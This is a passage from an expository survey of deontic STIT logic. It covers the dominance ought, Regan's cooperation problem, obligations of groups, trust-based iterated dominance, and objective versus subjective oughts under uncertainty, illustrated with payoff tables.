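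Second, an agent that ought to see to it that A also ought to see to everything that A implies. This leads to a puzzle from the philosopher Alf Ross. If you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it, because posting it is one way of doing either. The deliberative version does not help, because you could also leave the letter on the table. The usual defence is that the weaker obligation is true but incomplete, and does not permit you to burn the letter, since every optimal act still involves posting it.

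### How often the operator yields an obligation

The junction is typical because, in most interactions that need thought, the better act depends on what another agent does, and the dominance ought then requires neither act. The problem grows with the number of agents. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has two acts and that in each state either one is equally likely to be better, independently of the other states. With one other agent that also has two acts, the chance that the same act is better in both states is one half. With ten such agents there are 1,024 states, and the chance that the same act is better in all of them falls to 1 in 2¹⁰²³.

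Unlikely accidents can also cancel an obligation. A state may contain histories with different outcomes, because chance or later choices can still affect what happens. Suppose that on one history in a million a student who studies under the lenient examiner falls ill and the outcome is worth 0. Slacking is worth 5 in that state, so not every history in which she studies is at least as good as slacking. Studying therefore no longer dominates slacking, and she is no longer obligated to study.

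Defenders of the dominance ought can reply that it is meant to give only the obligations on which all reasonable theories of choice agree. If every optimal act guarantees A, and a rule for choosing acts permits only optimal ones, then every act the rule permits also guarantees A. An agent who follows the rule will therefore see to it that A. Stronger rules can only add obligations, so a designer can rely on the results of the dominance ought before settling how the machine should treat risk.

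The reply is sound, but it covers fewer decision rules than it may seem to. Maximin, which ranks acts by their worst possible outcome, can rank a dominated act equal to the act that dominates it. So can expected value when some states have probability zero. Both rules therefore need a tie-breaking rule. Evidential decision theorists reject dominance itself in cases like Newcomb's problem.

The operator can still rule out bad acts when it cannot select a best one. In an exercise from *Session 10*, Rick and Morty are organising a party and would like guests A and B to come:

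| | Morty invites A | Morty invites B | Morty does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rick invites A | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Rick invites B | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Rick does nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Inviting A and inviting B each strongly dominate doing nothing. Rick therefore ought to invite A or B, but he has no obligation to invite A in particular. The same is true of Morty.

One way to get more obligations is to assume that the other agents will avoid such bad acts. *Deontic Reasoning with Incomplete Trust* (Bentzen 2011) generalises Horty's account in this way, using the game-theoretic idea of a rationalisable choice. In the ambulance table, the northbound car ought to brake, because braking gives 6 rather than 5 if the ambulance brakes and 10 rather than −100 if the ambulance goes. The ambulance has no obligation under Horty's definition, but if it trusts the northbound car to do what it ought, it can ignore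 the right-hand column and ought to go.

Misplaced trust can do harm, since the ambulance crashes if the other driver fails to brake. Bentzen therefore considers both situations where trust improves things and situations where it does not. In the original junction table, this kind of trust would not help, because neither car has a dominated act that the other could trust it to avoid.

### Removing the values

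Bartha objects that Horty's shared values suit only a utilitarian. He also points to the book's theorem that if a group makes a joint choice that is right in the orthodox sense, each member's own choice is right too. This is false in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent has their own values. Bartha recommends replacing the single scale of values with preference orderings, one for each agent or group, which need not rank every pair of outcomes. The framework could then represent contractarian theories, which base morality on what agents with different interests could agree to.

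Van Berkel and Lyon instead removed the values altogether. They worried that moral problems are often hard to quantify and that each way of assigning numbers brings its own puzzles. Their models mark certain histories at each moment as ideal for each agent. An agent must have at least one choice cell in which every history is ideal, and no cell may contain both ideal and non-ideal histories. An agent ought to see to it that A if A is true on all its ideal histories.

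They prove that the same formulas are valid in these models as in models where dominance over numerical values determines the obligations. Part of the proof is to find suitable values for any given pattern of ideal acts. At a single moment, it is enough to assign 1 to the histories on which every agent takes an ideal act and 0 to the rest. If all the other agents take ideal acts, an agent gets 1 by taking an ideal act and 0 otherwise. If any of them does not, the agent gets 0 whatever it does. The ideal acts therefore dominate the non-ideal ones, and the obligations are unchanged.

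The laws of the dominance ought do not commit anyone to utilitarianism. A legislator could mark the ideal acts by consulting a statute, or a Kantian by testing maxims, and both could use the same logic. *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021) also uses a non-utilitarian obligation operator, which it distinguishes from those of Horty and his successor Murakami.

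The result answers only part of Bartha's criticism. Two rival firms might each do better by polluting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint restraint to joint pollution. We can mark polluting as ideal for each firm, and the construction then gives the value 1 to the history on which both pollute. The individual obligations match the firms' interests, but the shared value ranks joint pollution first, contrary to both firms' preferences. Van Berkel and Lyon's language has no operator for the obligations of groups, so no formula in it can express this problem. Their models also take as given which acts are ideal, whereas Horty's theory derives this from the outcomes.

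Numbers are also useful for working out what an agent ought to do after it has already failed in a duty. In an example of Horty's that *Session 10* retells, Anne ought to fly to see her aunt, and if she doesn't go she ought at least to telephone. This is straightforward with graded values, because a visit is worth 8 and, once it is too late to visit, the histories on which she telephones are the best ones left.

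Suppose instead that each complete history is worth 1 if it includes a visit and 0 otherwise. Once Anne has stayed at home, all the remaining histories are worth 0, so she is no longer obliged to call. Van Berkel and Lyon show that any such two-valued assignment has a similar problem when two agents each choose between two acts. They avoid it by letting the value of a history differ from moment to moment.

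### Ten readings of "ought implies can"

Without fixed values, logicians can also vary the laws. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, which the same two logicians wrote for a 2020 conference and posted in April 2026, uses this freedom to compare ten versions of the principle that ought implies can. The versions differ mainly in what "can" means, and seven of them place a condition on A that we can test at the junction. Each of the three columns below gives an A that someone might tell the westbound car to see to, and each row gives the condition that A must meet before it can be obligatory.

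| Reading of "can" | Condition on A | There is no crash | It is snowing | The northbound car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual possibility | A can be true | yes | yes | yes |
| Ability | the car can guarantee A | yes | yes | no |
| Violability | A can be false | yes | no | yes |
| Refrainability | the car can see to it that it does not see to A | yes | no | yes |
| Opportunity | A can be true and can be false | yes | no | yes |
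| Ability and opportunity | the car can guarantee A, and A can be false | yes | no | no |
| Control | the car can guarantee A and can guarantee not-A | no | no | no |

Horty's logic implies the ability reading. This reading correctly gives the westbound car no duty to make the northbound car brake, but it still allows the empty obligation about the snow. Requiring both ability and opportunity gives the most sensible result, because avoiding the crash is then the only possible duty of the three. The control reading, which the philosopher Michael Stocker arguably held, is too strong for shared outcomes. Neither car can guarantee a crash alone, so on this reading neither could ever have a duty to avoid one.

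Of the other three readings, logical possibility is weaker, requiring only that an agent's obligations do not contradict one another. The last two, inspired by Jaakko Hintikka, are of a different kind. If an agent ought to see to something, then on one reading it ought to be possible, and on the other it ought to be within the agent's power.

Van Berkel and Lyon arrange sixteen proof systems by strength, with Horty's logic as the strongest, and find the weakest system in which each reading holds. From this they derive an "endorsement principle", which identifies the readings people must accept if they accept others. For example, anyone who accepts the ability reading must also accept the actual possibility and logical possibility readings, but the demand that an agent ought to be able to fulfil its obligations is independent of all three.

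The readings that require that A can be false do not hold for every obligation in these systems. Van Berkel and Lyon make these readings hold by restricting the principle to deliberative obligations, and for the control reading they count only obligations whose violation the agent can guarantee. They concede that this may look ad hoc, since it includes the condition in the definition of the obligation instead of deriving it from what the agent can do.

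## When individual and group obligations come apart, 1980 to 2021

The dominance ought assigns obligations to one agent at a time. Two decades before Horty's book, the philosopher Donald Regan asked whether agents who each do what they ought will also achieve a good outcome together.

### Regan's two buttons

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or leave it alone. Neither can influence the other, and each outcome has one value for both:

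| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, Whiff and Poof have each done the best thing open to them, because pushing alone would have lowered the value from 6 to 0. Both have therefore satisfied act utilitarianism, which corresponds to Horty's "orthodox" standard, but together they have missed an outcome worth 10. They would also have satisfied it by both pushing, so act utilitarianism is compatible with the best outcome here but does not guarantee it. In Horty's terms, a joint act can be wrong even when all its parts are right, although every part of a right joint act is right.

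Regan also gives an example with the same structure as the junction. The outcome is worth 3 if both agents push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Both agents satisfy act utilitarianism only when exactly one pushes, so whenever both satisfy it, they get the best outcome. But if they reason that agents in the same position should act alike, they will both push and miss that outcome, just as both cars would brake.

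One proposed repair, which Regan credits to Peter Singer and others, gives each agent a share of the credit for a joint result instead of counting only the difference its own act makes. This gives bad advice in two cases Regan describes, where each of 100 agents can either produce 1 unit alone or join a project that needs at least 60 participants. If the project is worth 110 units and the other 99 agents have joined, the last agent's share would be 1.1, so by this rule it should join, although it would add nothing to the project. If the project is worth 50 units and 59 others have joined, the next agent's share would be 50/60, or about 0.83, so by this rule it should stay out, although joining would secure all 50 units.

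### Cooperating with whoever else is cooperating

Regan wants a moral theory to be adaptable, which means that the agents who satisfy it, whatever their number, are certain to produce the best outcome they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proves that no theory can be adaptable if it only selects acts from a list such as "push" and "don't push".

The proof uses the two buttons. Suppose a theory of this kind is adaptable, and Poof does not push. If Whiff is the only one who satisfies the theory, he must produce the best result he can alone, so not pushing is the only act the theory can permit him. Since the theory judges him by his act alone, he satisfies it whenever neither of them pushes. The same argument applies to Poof. When neither pushes, both satisfy the theory but the outcome is worth only 6, although pushing together would have produced 10, so the theory is not adaptable.

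An adaptable theory must therefore require something besides the act. Regan's own proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, requires each agent to go through five steps:

1. Be ready to join with others in producing the best outcome.
2. Identify the other agents who are willing and able to do the same.
3. Find out how everyone else is acting or is disposed to act.
4. Work out the best joint plan for the cooperators, given what the others do.
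5. Carry out one's own part of that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both complete these steps, they recognise each other as cooperators and push their buttons. If Poof is not a cooperator and does not push, Whiff should not push either, because a lone cooperator does what act utilitarianism requires.

The second step is the hardest because whether Poof counts as a cooperator depends partly on whether he correctly identifies Whiff as one, and that depends in turn on Whiff. Regan uses a chapter and an appendix to show that a procedure can avoid this apparent circle in finitely many steps.

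*Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about the book, drew several objections. One reader argued that Whiff and Poof could just talk. The blogger replied that if they agreed to push and then perversely did not, each would still have satisfied act utilitarianism. Another reader imagined buttons that stop working before the agents have had time to identify each other. Two cooperators would then never push, while two act utilitarians might. Regan anticipated this type of case by excluding the side effects of the decision procedure from his definition of adaptability, and he concedes that his theory has a defect here. His result concerns agents who succeed in following the theory, so it does not cover those who try and fail.

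### Obligations of groups

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the pair ought to push, although neither agent alone ought to. This avoids any fixed decision procedure. The blogger found the idea of a set having an obligation "a bit obscure", since individuals make the decisions, but Horty's framework gives it a definite meaning.

A group's acts are the combinations of its members' acts, and the states it faces are the combinations of choices by everyone outside it. One joint act can therefore dominate another, just as one individual act can. If the group has finitely many acts, it ought to see to it that A when every optimal joint act guarantees A.

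The two cars are the only agents at the junction, so as a pair they face no uncertainty about what others will do. Their optimal joint acts are the two worth 10, so the pair ought to see to it that exactly one car brakes. Neither car has this obligation individually, because neither can guarantee the result, and neither is obliged to brake or to go. The pair can therefore violate its obligation by crashing even though neither car violates an obligation of its own.

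A group can have an obligation that one of its members lacks, even when that member could fulfil it alone. The only optimal joint act for Whiff and Poof is for both to push, so the pair ought to see to it that Whiff pushes. Whiff can see to that himself, but he has no obligation to, because pushing is worse than not pushing if Poof does not push.

Tamminga and Hindriks therefore distinguish individual obligations from member obligations, which require an agent to help its group meet the group's obligation. Whiff has a member obligation to push, but no individual one. This fits the common thought that he should do his part. The distinction is less helpful at the junction, where a driver could help ensure that exactly one car brakes either by braking or by going.

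### Conflicts between obligations

An agent's obligation can differ from that of a group it belongs to, but with shared values and finitely many acts, the two cannot contradict each other. If the agent's part in an optimal joint act is not optimal for the agent, it can be replaced by an optimal act that weakly dominates it. The new joint act is at least as good whatever outsiders do, so it is also optimal for the group and fulfils both obligations.

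In *Moral conflicts between groups of agents* (2008), Barteld Kooi and Allard Tamminga studied when one or two groups can have incompatible obligations under one or two moral codes. They use formulas to express what a group ought to see to in the interest of another group or in its own interest. In their logic, a conflict is impossible only when a single group is subject to a single code.

The two polluting firms show a conflict between codes. In each cell below, the first number is the value for firm A and the second is the value for firm B:

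| | Firm B restrains itself | Firm B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm A pollutes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Firm A ought to pollute in its own interest, because polluting gives it 4 rather than 3 if the other firm restrains itself, and 1 rather than 0 if the other firm pollutes. Kooi and Tamminga measure a group's interest by the average of its members' values. Firm A's restraint raises the pair's average from 2 to 3 in the first case and from 1 to 2 in the second, so firm A ought to restrain itself in the pair's interest. The logic represents this conflict but does not determine which interest should prevail.

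Conflicts can arise even under one code if two groups overlap. Suppose Ann can work at the north end of a flood barrier and Carl at the south end, while Beth must choose an end to help. If Ann and Carl both work, each relieves the pressure on the other's end, and both ends hold wherever Beth goes (value 2). If only one of them works, that person's end holds only if Beth helps there (value 1). Otherwise both ends fail (value 0).

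The best joint act for Ann and Beth is for Ann to work and Beth to go north. This is at least as good as any alternative if Carl works, and better than all of them if he does not. By the same reasoning, Beth and Carl ought to see to it that Beth goes south. The two pairs have the same values and know the same facts, but they cannot both fulfil their obligations. The three together have no obligation about where Beth goes, since the outcome is worth 2 either way if Ann and Carl both work. A theory that assigns obligations to every group therefore needs a way to decide which group's obligation an agent should act on, and dominance does not provide one.

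### Whether group obligations reduce to individual ones

Statements about a group's obligations might still be shorthand for more complicated statements about its members. In *Expressivity Results for Deontic Logics of Collective Agency*, Tamminga, Duijf and Van De Putte compare 27 formal languages to find out which notions of group agency and obligation can be translated into others. In 2021 they proved that one standard language for individuals cannot express a central notion about groups.

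They assume that groups are just sets of agents and that group acts are sets of individual acts. There are finitely many agents, each with finitely many acts. Every combination of acts is either ideal or not, and at least one is ideal. An act is admissible if it is optimal in Horty's sense when the only two values are ideal and not ideal.

The individual language has statements for ordinary facts, what is settled, what each agent sees to and whether each agent performs an admissible act, and these can be combined with "not" and "and". This is enough to express individual abilities, omissions and obligations. The theorem is that, for any group with at least two members, no statement in this language is equivalent to "the group performs an admissible act". This remains true under any consistent background assumptions stated in the language.

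A variation on the junction illustrates the proof. Suppose a combination is ideal if exactly one car brakes, and the only basic facts in the language are which cars brake. Now add a bridge and an underpass, so that each car also chooses a level. If the cars choose the same level, a combination is still ideal only if exactly one brakes. If they choose different levels, their paths don't cross, so every combination is ideal.

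The same statements in the individual language are true at both junctions. At each, every act open to either car is admissible, and each car can determine whether it brakes but not whether the other does. At the original junction, however, the pair ought to see to it that exactly one car brakes. At the new one it has no such obligation, because both cars may brake if they are on different levels. The statement about the pair's obligation is therefore not equivalent to any statement in the individual language. The general proof duplicates every agent's acts in a similar way, and also uses a companion construction in which combinations with mismatched labels are never ideal.

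Once we know the available acts and which combinations are ideal, we can work out which group acts are admissible, so the theorem does not show that a group's obligations are independent of facts about individuals. The individual language fails because it cannot describe the ideal combinations directly. If we add the sentence "this outcome is ideal", the problem disappears for the group of all agents, which acts admissibly exactly when the outcome is ideal, but one could dispute whether that sentence is about individuals. The three logicians accept that a richer individual language might succeed, so they do not claim to have refuted methodological individualism, the view that the acts and interactions of individuals can explain every social phenomenon.

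Dividing outcomes into ideal and non-ideal also affects how well their models fit Regan's problem. If only joint pushing is ideal, Whiff ought to push, because he can't reach an ideal outcome otherwise. But this division treats the outcomes worth 6 and 0 as equally bad, which removes the risk that made his choice difficult.

### Trusting others to avoid dominated acts

Even if group obligations do not reduce to individual ones, agents may acquire more individual obligations by making assumptions about each other. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2019), a course outline, traces work from Horty's logic to versions closer to game theory, including Tamminga's 2013 logic for strategic games. In Tamminga's logic, each group has its own ranking of outcomes, and an act is obligatory if it strongly dominates every alternative and permitted if it weakly dominates every alternative.

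Tamminga used conditional permissions to define a Nash equilibrium, a combination of acts in which no agent can do better for itself by changing only its own act. A combination is an equilibrium exactly when each agent is permitted, in its own interest, to do its part given what the others do. In Regan's example, both agents pushing is an equilibrium, and so is neither pushing, so the concept does not solve Regan's problem.

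Suppose one agent ought to perform an act, and another ought to respond in a certain way given that act. In this logic, it does not follow that the second agent ought to respond in that way. This is why the ambulance driver's obligation to go depended on trusting the other driver to brake.

In *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types* (2009), Bentzen applies this kind of trust repeatedly. His procedure deletes every agent's dominated acts, then repeats this on the smaller table until no dominated acts remain. At trust level *n*, an agent ought to see to it that A if every act it still has after *n* rounds guarantees A. Level 1 is Horty's dominance ought.

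Suppose Ann and Ben are mountain rescuers who can each climb a steep direct route, walk up a path or stay at base. Ann is more experienced, and Ben is likely to get into trouble if he sets out alone.

| | Ben climbs | Ben walks | Ben stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann climbs | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Ann walks | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Ann stays | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The obligations appear one round at a time:

1. Ann does better to walk than to stay, whatever Ben does, so she ought not to stay. No other act is dominated yet.
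2. If Ben trusts Ann not to stay, he can ignore the bottom row. Staying is then his worst act, so he ought to set out.
3. If Ann trusts Ben to reason in this way, she can ignore the right-hand column. Climbing now beats walking, by 10 to 4 or by 7 to 6, so she ought to climb.
4. If Ben trusts Ann to climb, he ought to climb too, because 10 is better than 7.

Horty's definition yields only the first obligation. Bentzen proves that moving to a higher level never cancels an obligation or makes an agent's obligations conflict. The process must end because each agent has finitely many acts.

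The procedure deletes all dominated acts in a round together because the order of deletion can otherwise affect the result. In Bentzen's example, one agent has an act worth 2 whatever the other agent does, an act worth 0 or 1 depending on the other's choice, and a third act with those two values reversed. The first act dominates the other two. If we delete only one of them, the other agent acquires an obligation that depends on which one we deleted. If we delete both, the other agent may choose either of its own acts. The order does not matter if we delete an act only when some alternative is strictly better in every state, as at each step of the rescue.

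### When the trust is justified

Bentzen assumes that the agents know one another's options and agree on the values, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He lets the context determine whether they are also justified in trusting one another. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, he associates trust with situations in which misplaced trust could do more harm than well-placed trust would do good.

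Ann's decision to climb is such a situation if she expects that Ben, if he comes, will walk. Climbing then yields 1 more than walking if he comes but 2 less if he stays, so it is better on average only if the chance of his staying is below one third. She needs evidence about Ben's beliefs as well as his character. A conscientious Ben might still stay at base if he feared that Ann would stay too, because staying would then be his best response. Each further round adds another assumption of this type, so an obligation that appears only at level 4 has weaker support than one at level 1, even though both follow from the same table.

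Trust of this kind does not help Whiff and Poof, since neither has a dominated act. Bentzen finds the same obstacle in a story about two friends who cannot communicate and must each decide whether to go into town. The outcome is worth 3 if both go, 2 if both stay, and 1 if only one goes. He suggests extending trust to groups, perhaps with Horty's group ought. This might lead both friends to go, but he notes that it would not help if both staying were as good as both going. The junction has the same difficulty, because its two best outcomes are equally good.

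### Group plans

A group can choose between equally good outcomes by adopting a plan. In 2017 Tamminga and Hein Duijf asked when a plan succeeds if a group's members publicly adopt it to coordinate their acts. We can think of a plan as a set of permitted acts for each member. The plan is safe to follow if every combination of permitted acts is optimal for the group.

"Exactly one of us brakes" describes the right result at the junction but does not work as a plan, because it leaves each car free to brake or go. All four combinations remain possible, including the crash. "The westbound car brakes and the northbound car goes" does work, as does the reverse. A plan does not have to fix every detail. At the flood barrier, Ann, Beth and Carl can agree that Ann and Carl will work, while leaving Beth free to choose an end.

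Once the cars have adopted a successful plan and each expects the other to follow it, each car's conditional obligations determine what it ought to do. The plan thus turns the pair's obligation into one obligation for each car.

These obligations still depend on trust. Regan observes that the parties to an agreement often keep it only because each expects the other to keep it, so agreements cannot simply replace cooperation. The northbound driver also needs much stronger evidence than the westbound driver that the other will keep to the plan. If the westbound driver goes when he should brake, the cars crash, but if the northbound driver brakes when he should go, the outcome only falls from 10 to 6.

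## What the agent knows, 2011 to 2019

The dominance ought allows for ignorance of what others are doing now, but not of what has already happened, because it compares an agent's acts under every combination of simultaneous choices. If the foreman sends the miners down a shaft just as the rescuers place their sandbags, the rescuers have no obligation to block a shaft. But if the miners went down an hour earlier, their location is settled by the time the rescuers act, so it no longer counts as a state. If the miners are in shaft A, blocking that shaft is then the only optimal act, so the rescuers ought to block it. They have this obligation even though they know no more than before and cannot tell which act would fulfil it.

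In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) draws the further conclusion, which he calls "slightly terrifying", that the rescuers know they ought to take a gamble that may kill all ten miners. They know this because they can work out for themselves that, wherever the miners are, they ought to block a shaft.

### Adding knowledge to the tree

Logicians describe what an agent knows by specifying which situations it cannot tell apart. A situation is a moment together with one history through it. The agent knows that A if A is true in every situation it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Knowledge in this sense is never false. It is also idealised, since the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows.

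Jan Broersen's 2011 account of knowingly doing, on which Ramírez Abarca builds, combines this with stit. An agent knowingly sees to it that A if it knows that it sees to it that A. A driver who brakes at a junction may knowingly prevent a crash without knowing that braking also saved a hedgehog. The same distinction applies to ability. Anyone standing at a combination lock is able to open it in the stit sense, because entering the right digits is one of their available acts, but only someone who knows the digits can knowingly open it.

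### Betting on a hidden coin

Horty devised three puzzles to show that adding knowledge to the dominance ought is not enough. In Ramírez Abarca's version, Dolokhov places a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it from Nikolai, who can then bet on heads, bet on tails or sit out. A correct bet wins 10 roubles for the pair and a wrong bet wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in the value of sitting out, which is 5, 10 or 0.

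| | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolai bets on heads | 10 | 0 |
| Nikolai bets on tails | 0 | 10 |
| Nikolai sits out | 5, 10 or 0 | the same |

Because Dolokhov has already chosen, the two columns represent different moments rather than different states at one moment. Nikolai does not know which moment he is at.

Suppose sitting out is worth 5. The only optimal act is to bet on the side the coin shows. Nikolai does not know which bet he ought to make, but he knows that he ought to bet, because he ought to bet whether the coin shows heads or tails. This is the miners' problem with lower stakes. The conclusion that he ought to bet seems wrong because a bet may leave him with nothing when he could have had 5 for certain.

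If sitting out is worth 10, it ties with the correct bet. Both are optimal, so Nikolai has no obligation to sit out, whichever side of the coin is up. But he clearly should sit out, because this gets him the highest payoff without risk.

If sitting out is worth 0, the correct bet is again the only optimal act, and Nikolai knows that he ought to win. The principle that "ought" implies "can" holds in its usual form, since one of his acts guarantees a win. But he cannot knowingly win, so knowing that he ought to win does not help him choose.

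### Acts of the same type

Betting on heads when the coin shows heads and betting on heads when it shows tails are two different choice cells, because they contain histories through different moments. The plain model doesn't show that Nikolai does the same thing in both. In *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, Horty and Pacuit (2017) therefore added action types, repeatable kinds of act such as betting on heads. Each choice cell is then one performance of a type. Baltag, Canavotto and Smets use types to describe how acts interfere, whereas Horty and Pacuit use them to identify what an agent can do without knowing which moment it is at.

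Horty's *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (2019) uses types to define obligation. It assumes that the agent's ignorance is about which moment it is at, and that moments it cannot tell apart offer the same types. For finitely many acts, the definitions are:

1. *Ranking of types:* type T′ is at least as good as type T if, at every moment that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one, every history on which it performs T′ has at least as high a value as every history on which it performs T. T′ is better than T if, in addition, T is not at least as good as T′.
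2. *Optimal type:* an available type such that no other available type is better.
3. *Epistemic ought:* the agent ought to see to it that A if, at every moment it cannot distinguish from the present one, A is true on every history on which it performs an optimal type.

In the puzzle where sitting out is worth 10 at both moments, betting on heads is worth 10 at one moment and 0 at the other, and betting on tails is worth the reverse. Sitting out is therefore better than either bet and is the only optimal type, so Nikolai ought to sit out. The ranking is the same whichever way up the coin is, so he also knows that he ought to.

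### Counterparts instead of types

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, obtained the same verdicts by describing Nikolai's ignorance more precisely. He cannot see the coin, but he knows which act he is performing. When he bets on heads and the coin shows heads, he cannot distinguish his situation from one in which he bets on heads and the coin shows tails, but he can distinguish it from any in which he bets on tails or sits out. What he can and cannot distinguish links each of his acts to its counterpart at the other moment, so the model does not need action types.

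Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, develop this into two kinds of obligation. The objective ought is Horty's dominance ought, unchanged. For finitely many acts, they define the subjective ought as follows:

1. *Counterpart:* the counterpart of act K at a moment is the set of histories through that moment that the agent cannot distinguish from some history in K. (Their own term is "epistemic cluster".)
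2. *Subjective ranking:* K′ is at least as good as K if, at every moment that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one, and in every state at that moment, every history in the counterpart of K′ has at least as high a value as every history in the counterpart of K. K′ is better than K if, in addition, K is not at least as good as K′.
3. *Subjectively optimal act:* an available act such that no other available act is better in this ranking.
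4. *Subjective ought:* the agent subjectively ought to see to it that A if A is true on every history in every counterpart of every subjectively optimal act.

Suppose the coin shows heads and sitting out is worth 0 at both moments. Betting on heads is worth 10, and its counterpart at the other moment is worth 0. Betting on tails is worth 0, and its counterpart is worth 10. Each bet is therefore better than sitting out, but neither is better than the other. Nikolai subjectively ought to bet, but he has no subjective obligation to win, because either bet may lose. The 2019 paper mistakenly lists sitting out as optimal too, which would remove the obligation to bet. Ramírez Abarca corrects this in his thesis.

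The two oughts give these verdicts when the coin shows heads:

| Value of sitting out | Nikolai objectively ought to | Nikolai subjectively ought to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | bet on heads | no obligation to bet or to sit out |
| 10 | either bet on heads or sit out | sit out |
| 0 | bet on heads | bet on one side or the other |

### How the two oughts are related

Neither the objective nor the subjective ought implies the other. When sitting out is worth 10, Nikolai has a subjective but not an objective obligation to sit out. When it is worth 0, he has an objective but not a subjective obligation to win.

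However, the two oughts never contradict each other. With finitely many acts, the proof resembles the earlier one about individuals and groups. If an objectively optimal act is not subjectively optimal, some subjectively optimal act is better in the subjective ranking. That ranking covers the present moment, so the second act is at least as good as the first at that moment in every state, which makes it objectively optimal too. At least one act is therefore optimal in both senses. If the agent objectively ought to see to it that A and subjectively ought to see to it that not-A, this act would have to guarantee both A and not-A, which is impossible.

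The subjective ought is a better guide to action, because an agent always knows what it subjectively ought to do and can always do it knowingly. An agent can lack a subjective obligation to do something just because it does not know how to do it. In an example from Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding but do not know how, and their ignorance should excuse them.

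Ramírez Abarca uses the distinction to explain the miners' puzzle. In his view, the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts in the objective sense but not in the subjective sense.

This removes the obligation to gamble, but it does not create a subjective obligation to block neither shaft, which is what most people would advise. Blocking a shaft is better than blocking neither if the miners are in it and worse if they are not, so no act is better than another in the subjective ranking, and all three are optimal. Similarly, Nikolai would have no subjective obligation to sit out, whether doing so was worth 1 or 9. To recommend the safe option, a logic needs to account for how likely each possibility is, as Ramírez Abarca and Broersen did in 2021 by adding beliefs with probabilities.

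### Whether the logic needs types

Horty and Pacuit held that a logic of knowledge, action and obligation requires action types. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca disagreed, partly because of two conditions that come with action types.

One condition is that ignorance holds between whole moments. An agent can then know only what is settled, so the ordinary knowledge operator cannot express that Nikolai knows he is betting on heads. Horty and Pacuit have a second operator for this purpose, which weakens the objection. In their epistemic sense, an agent sees to it that A if the action type it performs guarantees A at every moment it cannot distinguish from the present one, so Nikolai sees to it that he bets on heads. The drawback is that an agent can never be unsure which type of action it is performing.

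The other condition is that indistinguishable moments offer the same types. It is hard to express as an axiom because the logic's formulas contain no terms for types. According to Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, capturing it would take infinitely many axioms. In 2023 it was still unknown whether Horty's logic has a complete set of axioms, from which one can derive every formula that is true in all its models.

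Ramírez Abarca also points out that Horty's ranking of types leaves out the sure-thing reasoning of his 2001 theory. The 2019 definition compares all the histories of one type with all those of the other, so the student has no epistemic obligation to study even though she does better by studying whichever examiner she gets. Comparing types state by state seems an easy repair. The first version of the subjective ought, from 2018, had the same gap.

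The approach without types was also unfinished. The 2019 proof that its axioms are complete covers a wider class of models, in which each history has one value for objective obligations and another for subjective ones. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen admit that using two values has no philosophical justification. By 2023 Ramírez Abarca had complete axioms for each kind of obligation separately, using a single set of values, but not for the two together.

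The later argument for doing without types is a theorem that Hein Duijf and colleagues proved for knowledge and ability in 2021, and that Ramírez Abarca extended to obligation. Types can be removed from any of Horty's models in which agents have finitely many acts. In the new model, two situations are indistinguishable to an agent exactly when, in the original, the agent could not tell their moments apart and performs the same type of act in both. Every formula of Horty's logic then has a translation that is true in the new model in exactly the situations where the formula was true in the original. The proof requires the subjective ranking to drop its comparison of states, so that it matches Horty's.

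The theorem shows that types are unnecessary for this purpose, but the modeller still has to decide which acts count as the same from Nikolai's point of view. Without types, the modeller makes that decision when describing what Nikolai can tell apart. A good reason to prefer this approach is that one could investigate what an agent can distinguish, whereas giving two acts the same label does not explain what they have in common.

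### Knowing what others are doing

The logic of subjective oughts depends on two assumptions about knowledge. The first, uniformity of historical possibility, ensures that every act open to the agent now has a counterpart at each moment the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. It rules out the case of a driver who does not know whether her brakes work, if "braking" means slowing the car. As with the two drivers who want the same parking space, the modeller can avoid the problem by describing the act as an attempt, here pressing the pedal.

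The second is the own-action condition, which says that an agent cannot distinguish two histories in the same choice cell, so it knows no more about the present than its own act settles. If the agent knows that A, then A is true on every history it cannot distinguish from the actual one, including every history in its choice cell, and so the agent sees to it that A in Chellas's sense. Knowing that A and knowingly seeing to it that A are then equivalent, even for facts such as the snow, which every agent sees to in that sense.

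At the junction, therefore, neither car can know what the other is choosing. Suppose the westbound car brakes. Its choice cell contains h1, on which the northbound car brakes, and h2, on which the northbound car goes. The westbound car cannot distinguish these histories, so it knows that there will be no crash but not whether the other car is braking. The result holds generally because, by the independence of agents, each of an agent's acts is compatible with every choice open to the others. An agent can therefore never tell from its own act which of several choices another agent is making.

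The condition is plausible for two strangers who choose at the same instant, but more doubtful for cars that run the same software or have agreed on a plan. One could argue that the other car might still depart from the plan, so the first car has only strong evidence, not knowledge. But people ordinarily claim to know that a careful friend will stop at a red light, even though she could drive through it. If the condition holds, every such claim about a simultaneous choice is false. Ramírez Abarca accepts the condition as a limit on the cases his logic covers.

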